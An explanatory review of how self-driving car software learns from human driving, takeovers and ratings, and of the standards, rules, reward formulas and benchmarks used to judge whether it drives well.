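# Learning from human demonstrations and feedback in self-driving cars: the methods and where they fall short

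## How a driving model is trained and where people come in

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers long built that software as a chain of separate parts: one detected objects, another predicted where they would go, a third planned a path and a fourth moved the wheel and pedals. Much current research replaces the chain with one neural network that learns from examples. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system end-to-end if its training tunes everything towards the final driving behaviour, even when the network still contains recognisable pieces, such as a map of the nearby lanes.

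People supply much of what these networks learn. They drive while the car records them, take the wheel when the software errs, score its choices, and investigate why something went wrong. Papers often mix these signals with scores from formulas or other models. The distinction matters because a formula can only check what somebody thought to include in it.

### Inputs and outputs

The core of a driving model is its driving policy, a learned function that maps what the car senses to what it does next. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual inputs: images from six to eight cameras around the car, distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner), the car's own speed and steering angle, and, in newer models, a written instruction. The output is usually a trajectory, a planned path with its timing. Some policies output steering,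 throttle and brake commands directly, but engineers can check a trajectory for collisions before a separate controller turns it into wheel and pedal movements. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a policy that takes in the last two seconds of input and returns 64 future points at ten per second, each with a position and a heading.

A self-driving car may find a delivery van stopped in its lane on a street with one lane in each direction, while another car approaches from the far end. The navigation command is "go straight". In the dataset presented in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the command has only three values (straight, left, right) and doesn't specify speed or how to move around objects, so the policy has to choose the manoeuvre itself. It could stop behind the van and wait, or pull out at once and return to its lane before the other car arrives. Which of these is sensible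 depends on the gap to the oncoming car, which changes every second.

The scene is common enough to be a standard test. ScenarioRunner, the scenario library of the CARLA driving simulator, includes a scenario in which an obstacle on a two-way road forces the car into the opposite lane. *Alpamayo-R1* uses the label "nudge preparation" for the wait, when the car has a reason to move around something but traffic prevents it for now.

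### Supervised and driverless cars

In a supervised system, which the industry calls Level 2, a person sits behind the wheel and must watch the road. In a driverless system, Level 4, nobody has to watch the road, and the car must deal with the van on its own. The person in a supervised car can give feedback on any trip by taking control, which is called a takeover. A driverless car in service has no one in the driver's seat to take over, so its operator relies on recordings and on reports from riders and neighbours. Companies can still collect takeovers from test drivers during development.

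Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, once relied heavily on manual driving data but now has far more driverless mileage, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that supervised miles cannot replace driverless ones, because a human supervisor may unconsciously smooth over novel situations. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president also argues that better AI is not enough to deploy such cars safely at scale. Waymo is not a neutral source, since it has a head start to defend, but its point about supervisors is plausible. If a supervisor brakes early behind a van, the data won't show what the car would have done a second later.

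### The order of training

Training normally begins with imitation learning. Engineers collect pairs of an observation *o* and the trajectory *y* that a person drove from there. They then adjust the policy π until its output differs from the human one as little as possible on average:

minimise (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

Here L measures the difference and N is the number of examples. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines post-training as any later refinement that uses supervision beyond those recordings. One reason the paper gives for it is that small errors lead a copied policy into situations that its training data hardly contain (covariate shift). The other is that the copying loss misses important differences in driving quality. Two trajectories can be equally far from the human one even though one includes hard braking for no reason and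 the other is smooth.

*Alpamayo-R1* describes one example of this training. NVIDIA started with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. The company trained it to produce trajectories, then to write out the reason for each driving decision, and finally refined it with reinforcement learning. People contribute mostly at the second stage, but human-verified explanations make up only about a tenth of the planned data. Models such as GPT-5 write the rest, and another model grades the reasoning in the last stage.

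The new version is then tested in simulation. Waymo (2026) describes billions of miles of virtual driving, which expose its software to complex situations before it faces them on public roads. If the company judges the new version safe, it releases it and then reviews how the cars drove. At Waymo, this review feeds back into training. Software called the Critic flags poor driving in the recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains on them. It then checks the fix with the simulator and the Critic before deciding whether the new version is safe. Most of this runs automatically, which leaves engineers free for the hardest cases. Academic work rarely repeats this cycle. Yang and colleagues find that researchers mostly use takeovers and similar field signals as a fixed dataset for a single round of training.

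### The four human signals

Suppose a person drives up to the van, waits four seconds for the other car to pass, and goes round. The recording of this is a demonstration, and it gives the model one answer. It doesn't show whether going straight away would also have been fine, or how bad it would have been to go two seconds later. Guan and colleagues describe a logged trajectory as "one human driver's realization under one interaction history".

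A takeover provides different information. Suppose the software is driving, the car edges out past the van, and the person behind the wheel brakes. The braking is time-stamped and is fairly strong evidence that something was wrong, but it is less clear what. The car may have pulled out too early or passed too close to the van, or the driver may have been nervous about a manoeuvre that would have worked. What the driver does next is also a short demonstration, starting from a position that careful human drivers seldom reach.

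Raters, by contrast, can compare trajectories that nobody drove. Xu and colleagues had experts score three five-second trajectories for the same moment from 0 to 10, and made sure that at least one of them scored above 6. Waiting behind the van might get a 9, a brisk but safe pass a 7, and squeezing through in front of the other car a 1. The low score is the most valuable because ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of what not to do. Engineers can measure a new plan against the highly rated trajectories, as Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) does. They can also turn the scores into preference pairs, in which one of two trajectories is marked better, and train on those directly with direct preference optimization (DPO), but the scores don't include the raters' reasons.

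Engineers review recordings to find out why a car behaved as it did. Suppose the car waited behind a stopped van for three minutes although the road was clear. The recording may show that the software mistook the van for the last vehicle in a queue, or that it recognised the van correctly but kept predicting oncoming traffic that never came. The two failures look identical from outside. The diagnosis determines which data to collect, because more demonstrations of drivers passing vans might correct the first error but do little for the second.

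### Reward and reinforcement learning

A reward is a numerical score for a piece of driving. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the same scene several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Most methods add a penalty for straying far from the imitation-trained policy, so that the policy does not forget how to drive. In the van scene, a simple formula might give zero for any collision and otherwise add points for progress and smoothness. If progress counts for too little, the policy can learn to wait behind the van forever, and if it counts for too much, the policy learns to squeeze through. If all attempts earn about the same reward, the policy learns almost nothing from them. The reward can come from a formula or from a model trained to predict human judgements. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed rules often miss whether a car yielded at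 the right moment, which is most of what matters behind a stopped van.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the policy a recorded moment and compares its plan with a reference. The plan never changes what happens next. Waymo likens this to stepping into a video replay, where traffic moves but doesn't react to you. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan and has to plan again from wherever it ends up.

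The most common open-loop measure is the average displacement error (ADE), which is the distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over the time steps of the plan. If the human driver stopped behind the van, a plan that keeps the car one metre further back throughout has an ADE of 1 metre. So does a plan that keeps it one metre further left, with a corner in the path of the oncoming car. A safe pass through a large gap would score far worse than either, because the recorded driver happened to wait. Xu and colleagues also object that the measure compares the plan with only one future when several are reasonable.

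Better scoring rules help, but a model that scores well on recorded drives can still fail when it drives by itself. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes a moment from a recorded human drive and scores a model's four-second plan using rules about collisions, road edges and progress. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked only at the turns and found that the plans of four leading models succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time. When the same models drove turns by themselves in simulators built from real street recordings, the pass rate fell to between 9 and 68 percent, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

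The models planned well from where the human driver had put the car. But when a model drives on its own, it enters the junction pointing slightly wrong and has to plan from there. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry, three of the models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, though only when the car was rotated to one particular side. NAVSIM cannot detect this problem because the model's errors never move the car away from where a person drove.

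*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results. Across seven methods, displacement error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving score. A perfect predictor would reach −1, because a lower error should mean a better score, and with seven methods −0.36 is indistinguishable from chance. NAVSIM's rule-based score (PDMS) did much better, at 0.90 across eight methods. Those eight methods ranged from fairly weak to very strong, so the high correlation doesn't necessarily conflict with the failed turns. A score can rank methods well across that range and still be a poor way to compare the leaders, which are within a few points of each other.

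Closed-loop tests also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) finds that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, the standard closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, depends mostly on implementation details. Gao and colleagues also found that models passed an average of 64 percent of turns in the simulator their developers had used for training or reporting, but 36 percent in the other two simulators. A good closed-loop result in one simulator is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would drive on real streets than it seems.

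### Why driving is not like training a chatbot

Companies train chatbots in much the same order, starting with human examples and then using ratings and rewards. In the Waymo talk *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke compares trajectories to sentences and driving to a conversation. Yang and colleagues trace reinforcement learning for driving to work on language models, but warn that the methods do not transfer directly.

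A user can usually ignore a bad answer from a language model, but a car can't undo pulling out in front of another car. Trial and error therefore has to happen mostly in simulation, where the simulator's errors affect what the model learns. A driving model also has little time to generate and compare many plans while the car is moving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports taking 99 milliseconds from input to plan.

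Other road users also react while the car is still moving, whereas a chatbot's user generally waits for the reply. The driver coming towards the van may slow down or speed up on seeing the car edge out, but a recording shows only how that driver responded to what the original driver did.

The cases that matter most are very rare. Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult, unusual situations. Automatic filters picked out 0.1 percent of the distance, and human reviewers rejected 70 percent of that, leaving about 0.03 percent, or some 2,000 miles. A company that records ordinary driving and trains on all of it gets almost entirely easy cases, so someone has to search for the difficult ones.

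## Deciding what counts as good driving

Someone has to decide what a car should do before anyone can train it or evaluate its driving. A driver who waits behind a stopped van makes that decision by example, and a rater makes it afterwards by scoring the wait. Regulators and engineers also try to decide in advance. They can specify a kind of human driver that the car must match, build a computer model of that driver, write rules, or write a formula that awards points. All of these methods still depend on judgement, though some make that judgement much easier to find.

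### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The transport secretary must take the statement into account when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and must assess the whole fleet against it every year.

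The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls the phrase the legal benchmark for human drivers. This is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same phrase, and that a stricter test would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. The argument about measurement is weaker than it seems, because the department also reports that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged when it asked for evidence in 2025.

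The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for use in tests of automated lane keeping: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An assessor could in principle find such people and watch them drive.

The British draft describes behaviour instead. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code (the official guide to road rules), anticipating hazards, driving predictably and taking care around pedestrians and cyclists. They clearly rule out squeezing past the van when a car is coming the other way. But they don't specify how large a gap the car should wait for. A driver who waits for a very large one is arguably careful but not very competent.

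The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Trials in Britain are too small to show a statistically significant difference, crash rates vary between types of road, and crash figures are only available once the vehicles are in use. These are good reasons not to make a number the test for a first licence, but the decision will then rest on somebody's view of how the vehicle behaves in simulation, on test tracks and in trials. The technology trade association techUK supports this approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but asks for further guidance on how to apply the principles.

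Under one principle, when a safety assessment compares a vehicle with human drivers, or uses data from them, those drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and obedient to traffic rules. Ordinary traffic recordings include many drivers who don't meet this standard, so someone would have to filter them out.

The draft has no legal force yet. The department published it on 17 June 2026 and took responses until 9 September, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS. The department will next analyse the responses, and Parliament must then approve the final version. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the wider secondary legislation.

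### The Reference Driver

Engineers testing new driving software need to know what a careful and competent driver would have done in thousands of simulated conflicts, and they can't put a human driver through each one. Waymo and Delft University of Technology have built a model for this purpose, the Reference Driver. Waymo (2026) presents it as a benchmark for careful and competent driving and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated when an attentive driver would react to a threat. The Reference Driver also models how a driver chooses between braking and swerving, and how that choice changes as the situation develops.

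*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats all behaviour as an effort to minimise surprise. A surprise here is an observation that the driver neither expected nor wanted, such as a car coming the wrong way.

The model runs in short time steps. It estimates the other car's position from its apparent size and how fast that size grows. Growth below a threshold doesn't register, so the model detects a distant car's braking late, as people do. It then generates many possible paths for the other car and favours those that obey the rules of the road. If the other driver starts to break the rules, the model relaxes this preference.

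At every step the model also scores how badly its current plan fits its preferences, which are to keep its speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, keep a safety margin and not crash. When the running total of these scores passes a threshold, the model tries a limited number of new plans and picks the best of them. Until then it keeps to its current plan, which gives it a human-like delay. In one simulated run, with the car 1.5 seconds behind another at 15 metres per second, the model took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car in front was braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach the threshold. Moving a simulated foot to the brake took another 0.2 seconds, for a total reaction time of 1.4 seconds.

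Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a car ahead that brakes suddenly and an oncoming car that steers into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car on a side road turns right through a red light without giving way. The human data were 26 people's first responses to each of two versions of this situation, recorded in a Canadian driving simulator. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, which is impressive for a situation it wasn't tuned on.

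The model also crashes in situations where people crash. When the oncoming car steered straight at the driver at a moderate angle, most participants in a British simulator study hit it, and the model hit it in 82 percent of its runs. This fell to 52 percent when the model evaluated ten times as many plans. The model also crashed often in the harder version of the junction test, but it avoided every collision once the researchers removed the gradual build-up of surprise and had it replan at every step.

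A model meant to predict people should have these failures. But if the model is the standard, a self-driving car can meet it and still have crashes that quicker reactions would have prevented. There is a case for this, since few people would blame a human driver for failing to dodge a car that swerved at them, but it seems odd to excuse a computer for the time a person needs to move a foot between pedals. Matching the Reference Driver is therefore better treated as a minimum, which is how the British draft describes its own standard.

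It is also unclear whether the model represents careful and competent drivers in particular. Schumann and colleagues fitted it to what people did in experiments and on the road. About ten percent of the participants in the harder junction test crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model leaves distraction out. Its simulated drivers are therefore somewhat more attentive than the people in the data, but calling them "careful and competent" is still Waymo's interpretation. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, which has an interest in the standard used to judge its own cars. But the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check the model.

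The tests cover one other vehicle, which never reacts to what the model does. This works for a driver who suddenly swerves, but much less well for the decision to pull out around the van, where the oncoming driver may slow down to let the car through. As an alternative to the model, Schumann and colleagues tried a neural network trained on recorded traffic in the oncoming-car scenario, but it did not capture human behaviour well. They suspect this is partly because the recordings contain too few emergencies.

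### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Written rules don't require a model of how people think. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines mathematically what a car must do to avoid causing a crash. Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

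The simplest rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating throughout its reaction time, which is the worst thing it could do, and then brakes to a stop. The safe distance is however much further the rear car travels than the front one:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

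In this formula, v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, b_r is the rear car's minimum braking, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while reacting and reaches 21 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 40 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 36.8 metres and the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

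If the engineers assume that both cars brake at 8 m/s², the following distance shrinks to less than 13 metres, which puts the rear car just over one second behind the car in front instead of two. Both distances follow from the same physics. Somebody has to decide how hard the rear car should be ready to brake, mostly for reasons that are not mathematical. A low figure allows for wet roads and for passengers who find hard braking uncomfortable, while a high one lets the car fit into dense traffic.

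*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between acceptable, assertive driving and unacceptable, aggressive driving, and calls these notions social because they depend on what a particular society accepts. The braking figure is one of the values in the formula that depend on this acceptance. RSS also guarantees zero accidents only if every car follows it, which human drivers won't.

Even with agreed figures, RSS only sets a lower limit on good driving. A car that waits behind the van indefinitely keeps a safe distance, but the formula doesn't specify when the car should go.

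### Rulebooks

The van scene is hard partly because reasonable rules conflict. The car should make progress, stay in its lane and leave space around obstacles, but it may not be able to do all three. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) deal with this by ranking the rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed the method for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the parts maker Aptiv.

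A rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, so a car that has to break the limit does so briefly. A rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so slowing down reduces the violation even when a collision is unavoidable.

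The rulebook orders these rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule the first violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The car crosses because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so engineers don't have to decide how many metres of illegal driving are equivalent to one collision.

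Engineers can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other. In another example, a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within its lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. The highest rule is not to get stuck, and the lowest is to keep the path short. Between them are the rules to stay in lane and to leave enough room, neither of which outranks the other. These rules exclude stopping and favor the shorter path across the boundary over the longer one, but they don't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross the boundary. If the engineers rank lane-keeping higher, the car squeezes past, and if they rank clearance higher, it crosses.

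The ranking is easy to read and therefore easy to dispute, which is probably its main advantage over a learned policy. Its main weakness is that no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for any amount of a higher-ranked harm. This seems sensible when one option is a certain collision, but in ordinary traffic every option carries a small risk of collision, and a strict ranking would have the car accept any delay to reduce that risk slightly. To avoid this, designers have to decide which risks are too small to count, so they still make trade-offs when they define the rule.

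Censi and colleagues also show how a rulebook can take account of blame. Suppose the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or, after crossing the line, an oncoming car. If the designers make it more important to avoid collisions that are the car's fault than collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane. Most people would probably agree with that result. But the ranking is based on fault rather than harm, so it could also lead the car into a worse crash that someone else would be to blame for.

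The paper recommends that national regulations, drawn up after public debate, should ideally set the priorities. Developers would fill in the rest.

### Reward formulas

A reward formula uses fixed weights to trade off progress, collisions, comfort and anything else it counts. This avoids the rigid priorities of a rulebook, but the weights have to be right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found that the rewards in 19 research papers were often badly wrong.

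They used eight checks. Four of them identify definite faults:

- rewards for a way of driving instead of for its result
- a ranking of two drives that contradicts what people agree on
- too much tolerance of risk
- loopholes that a policy can learn, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress.

The other four are warning signs: a missing consideration, the same consideration counted twice, a formula designed by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

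To check the rankings, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everybody would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher in seven of the nine papers for which they could calculate both scores.

It is easy to design a scoring system that mistakenly rates crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 100 points for a 10-kilometre trip, spread evenly over the distance, and loses 40 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 points for progress and loses 40, so it ends up with 10, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

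A higher penalty fixes the order but may still allow far too many crashes. To find out how much risk a formula accepts, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of success *p* at which driving scores no better than staying parked:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

If the penalty in the example rises to 1,000 points, a crash halfway scores −950. The equation becomes 0 = 100p − 950(1 − p), which gives a *p* of about 0.905. A car that completes 9.5 trips for every crash, or has one collision per 100 kilometres, would therefore be acceptable under the formula. The penalty would have to be ten million points to raise that threshold to a million kilometres between collisions.

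Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that none of the nine formulas required safer driving than that of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. Under the most cautious formula, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still count as acceptable. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. All nine papers were academic research from 2021 or earlier, so the result provides little evidence about the formulas companies use today.

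One practical argument for low crash penalties is that a policy that hasn't learned to drive will crash often, and if it loses ten million points each time, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to the true value during training. The first answer is stronger now that training normally begins with imitation learning.

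At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or keeping out of the opposite lane. These habits usually go with good driving, and rewarding them gives the system something to learn from early in training. Behind the van, however, a penalty for entering the opposite lane discourages the manoeuvre that the car needs. Knox and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes (whether the car arrived, whether it hit anything and how long it took) and keeping any training hints separate from the true reward.

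Researchers mostly chose the numbers by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the formula until the trained policy drove acceptably. A formula designed this way may suit only one training algorithm and one set of test roads. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing rewards in money, which would at least make it easy to compare the cost of a collision with the cost of a minute's delay. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still paid too little attention to reward design, and that the right formula also depends on region, weather and type of road.

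### Law, custom and place

Drivers often break the law in ways that other drivers expect. In January 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States because their supervised driving software could let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Many people do this at an empty junction, but the law requires a full stop.

Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator, indicates that engineers had programmed the behaviour and specified when the car could do it. According to the report, the function worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, the car was at an all-way stop where every road had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla fixed the problem by disabling the function in a software update.

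A network that had copied rolling stops from human drivers would have no such switch. Its engineers would have to remove the rolling stops from the training data, penalise them in later training, or add a separate check that forces a full stop. Imitation learning copies local custom whether or not anybody has approved of it. Some customs are worth copying, but a company should at least know which ones it has chosen. A few laws leave no room for custom. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, for example, nobody defended them as following local habits.

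Crossing a solid line poses a different problem because the law itself depends on context. Britain's Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A car that never crosses the line gets stuck behind a stopped van, but ignoring the line is dangerous. Even a car that follows the rule correctly can get stuck if it mistakes the van for the end of a queue.

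Merging into dense traffic is harder to settle by law. Under RSS, with the figures used earlier and every car travelling at 20 metres per second, a merging car needs about 40 metres in front of it and another 40 behind it. Drivers who follow each other at 1.5 seconds leave gaps of 30 metres. A car that waits for an 80-metre gap will probably wait a very long time unless somebody slows down to let it in. At the higher braking figure, it needs 44 metres plus its own length, which is still more than the 30 metres available. Human drivers merge by signalling, edging over and relying on the driver behind to make room. One respondent to the British call for evidence warned that very cautious self-driving cars might provoke the people around them to drive more aggressively.

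Expectations also differ between places. In most of North America a driver may turn right at a red light after giving way, while most of Europe forbids this unless a sign allows it. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left" in Boston as a custom that surprises newcomers. A driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light changes to green. Even if nobody wants a self-driving car to make this turn, a car that doesn't expect it could hit someone.

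They propose an international rulebook for rules that apply everywhere, with regional rulebooks added to it. Engineers could learn some details from local data, such as how much room drivers leave around an obstacle, while keeping the safety rules fixed as the highest priority. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but somebody still has to decide whether a given clearance is a local habit or a safety rule.

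People talk about how much good driving differs between countries with more confidence than the evidence supports. Schumann and colleagues warn that their model may not transfer beyond the English-speaking countries whose scenarios they tested, because it contains assumptions about how other drivers behave and when it is acceptable to enter another lane. They didn't measure how wrong those assumptions would be elsewhere. Until someone does, a company that moves its cars to a new country has to test for the differences itself.

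### What passengers want

An obvious way to please passengers would be to copy how they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) tested this with 15 people in a driving simulator. The participants first did the driving, and in a later session they rode in a simulated self-driving car that used four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They were not told which was which.

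In a simulator study of fifteen people, participants tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They liked the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than they believed. Their preferences also depended on the traffic situation. A simulator study this small can't establish how much more defensive the car should be, but a preference for more defensive driving makes sense because drivers know what they are about to do and can change it, while passengers have to trust the car.

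A later simulator study, *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng et al., 2022), had similar results. Its 24 participants experienced two styles recorded from human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and a third generated by a machine-learning model. They found both human styles more comfortable and more natural than the model's. They found the defensive style the most comfortable, especially on difficult stretches of road, while participants who enjoy risk tended to see the aggressive style as more natural.

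These results complicate training a personal driving style from a customer's own recordings, because the recordings show how the customer drives, which isn't quite how the customer wants a car to drive. Asking people directly avoids that problem, and some researchers tune models to a style that the passenger chooses. But both studies asked only the people inside the car.

### Who should decide

The people queuing behind the car would like it to pull out around the van sooner, and a passenger who is late may too, but the oncoming driver would rather it waited. Knox and colleagues list many other interested parties, including pedestrians, cyclists, local residents, regulators and the company, and note that how much each one counts depends on the place and the vehicle. They found no established method for measuring how well a formula serves all of them.

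The most defensible approach is probably to let passengers choose among options that are safe and fair to everyone else, within publicly set limits. A passenger could then ask for gentler braking or a slower route. How close the car passes to a cyclist shouldn't be a comfort setting, because most of the risk falls on the cyclist. Tesla made this mistake with its rolling stop, which the person in the car could switch on even though anybody at the junction bore part of the risk.

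The British draft says that self-driving vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a company could not justify greater danger to cyclists by pointing out that passengers are safer. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object that another principle, which asks vehicles to be "considerate around" vulnerable people, appears weaker than the careful and competent standard. They have a point, since a driver can be considerate and still leave too little room.

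The division is harder to apply to everyday choices. A shorter following distance gets the passenger into a gap that might otherwise close, but puts the people in front at slightly more risk. Waiting behind the van keeps the oncoming driver comfortable but delays everyone in the queue. No regulator will write a rule for each of these cases, so the company decides through the drivers it records and the instructions it gives its raters. Passengers can complain or use another service, but a cyclist whom the car passes too closely isn't a customer, and the company may never hear about the incident unless it looks for such cases.

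## Collecting human driving and training a model to copy it

How a model drives depends on both the drivers a company records and what the company does with the recordings. The company has to discard unsuitable recordings, balance common and rare scenes, choose the form of the model's output, and then train the model.

### Early systems

The idea is almost forty years old. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads because collecting enough real ones seemed too difficult. The network steered the van at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace, along a 400-metre path through a wood.

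A later version did copy a person. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to match the steering. The network could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment at NVIDIA with a larger network and about 72 hours of driving. Their system, DAVE-2, turned a camera image into a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. On a typical trip in New Jersey, it steered the car about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

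### Whose driving to record

Bojarski and colleagues asked their drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise to drive as usual. But a company that employs its drivers can tell them how to drive, drop the bad ones, send them to difficult junctions and give their cars better sensors. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used only recordings of miles that Waymo's safety drivers had driven entirely by hand, to keep the quality high.

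Collecting data from customers' cars costs much less per mile, and these cars drive in more places and at more times of day, so they encounter more rare events. But companies don't choose these drivers for their skill, and the cars can record only what their factory-installed sensors detect.

Tesla is the best-known company that relies on customers for driving data. According to a company post reported in *NASDAQ-Titel Tesla-Aktie im Fokus*, owners had covered more than 8 billion miles with its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), by 18 February 2026. The software was driving during those miles while the owners watched, so a model trained to copy them would mostly learn to imitate the earlier software. The human demonstrations come from moments when owners take over and from the miles they drive themselves.

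A company with access to both trained drivers and customers should probably copy the trained drivers for ordinary driving and search customers' recordings for rare scenes. The company should still check how customers reacted in those scenes before a model copies them.

### Copying the other cars

A recording of a trip also contains the paths of nearby vehicles. While the recording car waits at a red light, another car may be turning across the junction, and that car's path is more useful than a few more seconds of waiting. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) used such paths as extra demonstrations.

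They first dropped any vehicle that the sensors lost sight of, that went more than 50 metres away, or that was off the road. They added up each remaining vehicle's changes of heading to get a total, *h*, and picked vehicles at random with probability proportional to exp(*h*/τ). A small τ strongly favours the vehicles that turn most, while an infinite τ makes every vehicle equally likely. They then redrew the scene from the chosen vehicle's position and trained an existing planner, PLUTO, as if that vehicle had made the recording.

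They tested the planner in a simulator on difficult scenes in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Recorded scenes | No neighbours | One neighbour, favouring turns (τ = 0.5) | One neighbour, all equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 49.6 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 |

With two neighbours per scene, the planner trained on 1,000 scenes scored 65.7, higher than the one trained on 10,000 scenes without neighbours. So the extra paths clearly help when recordings are scarce. The case for favouring vehicles that turn is weaker, because choosing neighbours evenly greatly lowered the score with 1,000 scenes but gave the best result with 10,000. The test also had at most 280 scenes, so the gain of 2.6 points with 100,000 recordings could partly be luck.

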